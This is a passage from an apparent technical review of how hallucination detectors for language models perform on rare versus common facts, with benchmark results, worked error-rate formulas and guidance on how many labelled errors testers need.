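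The first of these failures is more worrying for rare facts. A company might train a detector on ordinary questions, most of which the model answers correctly, and then use it on obscure questions, many of which the model gets wrong. If the detector behaved like the one trained on RAGTruth, it would flag too few of the wrong answers.

The most consistent method in *SHAM-Bench* was a judge, GPT-5-mini, that reasoned before marking errors. Its F1 was 0.54 on the RAGTruth summaries and 0.51 on the collection with many errors. Reasoning raised the average F1 of a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, from 0.30 to 0.44. The judges could compare each answer with reference texts, including texts retrieved for the open questions, but a search may find no such text for a very obscure fact.

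### Tests that sort errors by rarity

Few published tests report how well a detector works on rare and common facts separately. In a review of long-tail knowledge, Badhe and colleagues also argue that current evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare facts. The two most relevant tests suggest different answers, partly because they involve different kinds of detector.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to suggest films, toys or local businesses to about 300 users per catalogue. Each model received a user's 30 most recent choices, suggested ten more items without access to the catalogue, and gave its confidence in them. A suggestion counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the catalogue. Hallucinations made up 0.6–2.7% of film suggestions, 12–39% of business suggestions and 49–61% of toy suggestions. Average confidence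 stayed between 67% and 86%, so the models were underconfident about films and badly overconfident about toys.

Ravikumar then divided the users according to the popularity of an item they had chosen but the models had not seen. The results for toys were:

| Model | Popularity of the user's item | Suggestions in the catalogue | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | Higher | 52.1% | 34 points |
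| Mistral Large | Lower | 28.2% | 59 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher | 50.0% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lower | 40.0% | 35 points |

Adding the last two columns gives the average confidence, which was about 86% and 87% for Mistral Large and 74% and 75% for Claude. Confidence hardly changed, even though accuracy fell by 24 points for Mistral Large and 10 points for Claude.

The group with less popular items seems to have been small. Mistral Large's accuracy for all users was 50.7%, which is possible only if about 6% of its suggestions, equivalent to roughly 18 users, came from this group. The same calculation for Claude gives the same share. If users in the small group varied as much as those in the full sample, the group's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Mistral Large's drop in accuracy is much too large to be chance, but Claude's is only about two standard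 errors.

Filtering by confidence also barely helped. Ravikumar removed the least confident suggestions, using a conformal threshold meant to keep 80–95% of the correct ones. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, this reduced the hallucination rate by 1.65 percentage points at best and 0.02 in the median case. In 18 of the 48, the remaining suggestions had a higher hallucination rate than the full set.

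The wording of the request may explain some of this. Ravikumar suggests that the models rated how good a suggestion was, not how likely it was to be in the catalogue. When a new prompt referred to the catalogue, Llama's hallucination rate for businesses fell from 12.9% to 1.5%, though the prompt also changed what the model suggested. A real toy that the shop doesn't sell also counts as a hallucination in this test, so the findings may not hold for birthdays or diagnoses. The results are still good evidence that stated confidence can stay the same while accuracy falls on less popular items.

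Detectors that use internal states may show the opposite pattern. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divided wrong answers into two types by blocking the information a model takes from the subject's name. If this greatly changed the model's prediction, the error depended on something the model associated with the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. If it made little difference, the answer was closer to a blind guess, such as saying that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

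For LLaMA-3-8B, existing detectors separated the guesses from right answers with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93, but the AUROCs for errors based on associations were only 0.48–0.69. The guesses made up 99% of errors about the least viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71% of errors about the most viewed. If the AUROC for each type of error were the same at every level of popularity, detection would be easier on rare facts, with an average AUROC of about 0.89 for the least viewed subjects and about 0.80 for the most viewed.

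That conclusion depends on an assumption the study didn't test. Most of the right answers concerned popular subjects and most of the guesses concerned obscure ones, so a detector could have scored well by recognising how familiar the subject was. This is plausible, since the study concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. Among the least viewed subjects, only 5% of answers were right. A detector that flagged every answer in this group would catch all the errors but wouldn't help find the few right answers. A better test would compare right and wrong answers within the group.

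Rare facts can also produce the type of error that is harder to detect, for instance when a model knows a little about someone and draws the wrong conclusion. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used controlled experiments to study errors caused by misleading correlations. Models often made these errors with high confidence, and neither confidence thresholds nor classifiers on internal states detected them well. Larger models made them too.

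Rarity can be a warning sign of error, but a fairly weak one. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often the phrases in a question appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. On open trivia questions, these counts alone gave an AUROC of about 0.6. Adding them to the model's own probabilities raised the accuracy of one simple classifier from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 59% to 73% on Natural Questions. The second gain overstates the benefit of the counts, because a plain threshold on the model's probability already reached 64%.

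### Combining the groups

Testers can weight missed errors by each group's share of real questions, just as they can weight error rates. Let g_b be the share of questions in group b, ε_b the share of answers in that group that are wrong, and d_b the detection rate. A detector misses a fraction 1−d_b of the errors in each group, so the share of all answers that are wrong and unflagged is

$$M=\sum_b g_b\,\varepsilon_b\,(1-d_b).$$

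This assumes the model answers every question. If the detector flags every answer with confidence of t or less, M equals R_t, the share of questions that get a confident wrong answer.

Take the earlier example, with 80% common questions and 20% rare ones, and suppose the detector catches 90% of errors on common facts and 50% on rare ones:

| Questions | Share of questions | Wrong answers | Detection rate | Missed errors, as a share of all answers |
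|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 80% | 2% | 90% | 0.16% |
| Rare | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.00% |
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 58% | 3.16% |

If every question were about a common fact, the detector would miss errors in 0.2% of answers. The rate for the real mix of questions is about 16 times as high. Combining the correct overall error rate of 7.6% with the detection rate for common facts would give 0.76%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

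If the tester doesn't know the detection rate on rare facts, it could be anything from 0 to 100%. Missed errors on common facts contribute 0.16%, and those on rare facts contribute between 0 and 6%, so M must lie between 0.16% and 6.16% if the other figures are right. If the error rate on rare facts is also unknown, the upper bound rises to 20.16%, because every rare answer could be an undetected error.

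By the same formula, raising the detection rate on rare facts from 50% to 60% would reduce missed errors by 0.6 percentage points. Even perfect detection on common facts would reduce them by only 0.16 points.

### How many rare errors a tester has to label

To measure the detection rate on rare facts, a tester needs answers about rare facts that are known to be wrong. By the rule of three, a detector that catches all n such errors has a miss rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the detection rate is at least 95%, the tester therefore needs about 60 known errors, and the detector must catch them all. If it misses one, the tester needs about 93.

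Finding 60 errors takes more work when a model makes fewer of them. The tester would have to check about 200 answers on rare facts if the error rate were 30%, and about 1,200 if it were 5%. If the tester can find questions about rare facts only by sampling from all users' questions, and 20% of those are about rare facts, the tester would have to draw five times as many questions but check only the answers about rare facts.

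Many tests have far fewer errors than this. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for a detector on common-sense questions, but advises caution because only five of the 200 answers were wrong. A detector that caught all five errors in such a test could still have a true detection rate as low as 55%.

The labels can be useful even if the detector misses many errors. If it caught 30 of 60 rare errors, the estimated detection rate would be 50%, give or take about 13 points. In the example above, that estimate would narrow the range for M from 0.16–6.16% to about 2.4–3.9%. The tester should also count how many correct answers the detector flags, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

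Wrong labels can make such a test misleading. Obeso and colleagues checked their automatic labels on passages with errors they had inserted themselves. The labelling system found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If it labelled 200 answers on rare facts with the same accuracy, and 60 of them were wrong, it would mark about 48 of the wrong answers and 22 of the right ones as errors. A perfect detector would flag only the 60 wrong answers, so it would seem to catch just 48 of the 70 marked errors, or 69%.

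Human labels have problems too. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 errors that people had marked in the *SHAM-Bench* texts. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the missed ones, and it classified 64% as labelling mistakes. If GPT-5.4 was right and people had marked the other errors correctly, GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 89% of the real errors, not 75%. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, so the true figure could be anywhere between 75% and 89%, or outside that range.

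Labels can be least accurate for rare items. Ravikumar used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether suggestions were in the catalogue and compared its decisions with 201 human judgments. The model was wrong about 2% of the films, 8% of the businesses and 22% of the toys, most of which are obscure products. Its mistakes on toys went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so it estimated the overall hallucination rate well. But testing a detector requires the right label for each answer, so mistakes in either direction make the test less accurate.

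One way to get reliable labels with little effort is to ask about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) does this with invented concepts, and found that models treat them much as they treat rare real ones. If a model confidently describes an invented disease, a tester knows the answer is wrong without consulting a doctor. But tests on invented diseases can't show how often a detector would flag correct answers about real rare diseases, or whether it would notice a single wrong detail in a mostly correct description.

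### When people do the checking

A user can catch a wrong answer that a detector misses, but users often know too little about the subject to do so. *PhantomBench* points out that this is a particular concern in medicine and law, which have many rare and specialised terms.

The formula can include users' own checks by multiplying each group's missed errors by 1−h_b, where h_b is the share of those errors that users notice. Suppose users notice half of the missed errors on common facts and 5% of those on rare facts. In the example above, the rate of errors that nobody catches would fall only from 3.16% to 2.93%. This assumes that users check unflagged answers as carefully as they would without a detector, but the lack of a warning may make them less careful.

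Specialists with access to good sources can do better if they check unflagged answers, especially those on rare facts. Suppose the detector in the example also flags 10% of correct answers. It would then flag about 14 of every 100 answers, and about four of these would be wrong. A specialist who reviewed only the flagged answers would never see the three errors per 100 that the detector missed. About one in five unflagged answers on rare facts would be wrong, compared with only about one in 440 on common facts, so specialists would find the missed errors much faster by checking answers on rare facts.
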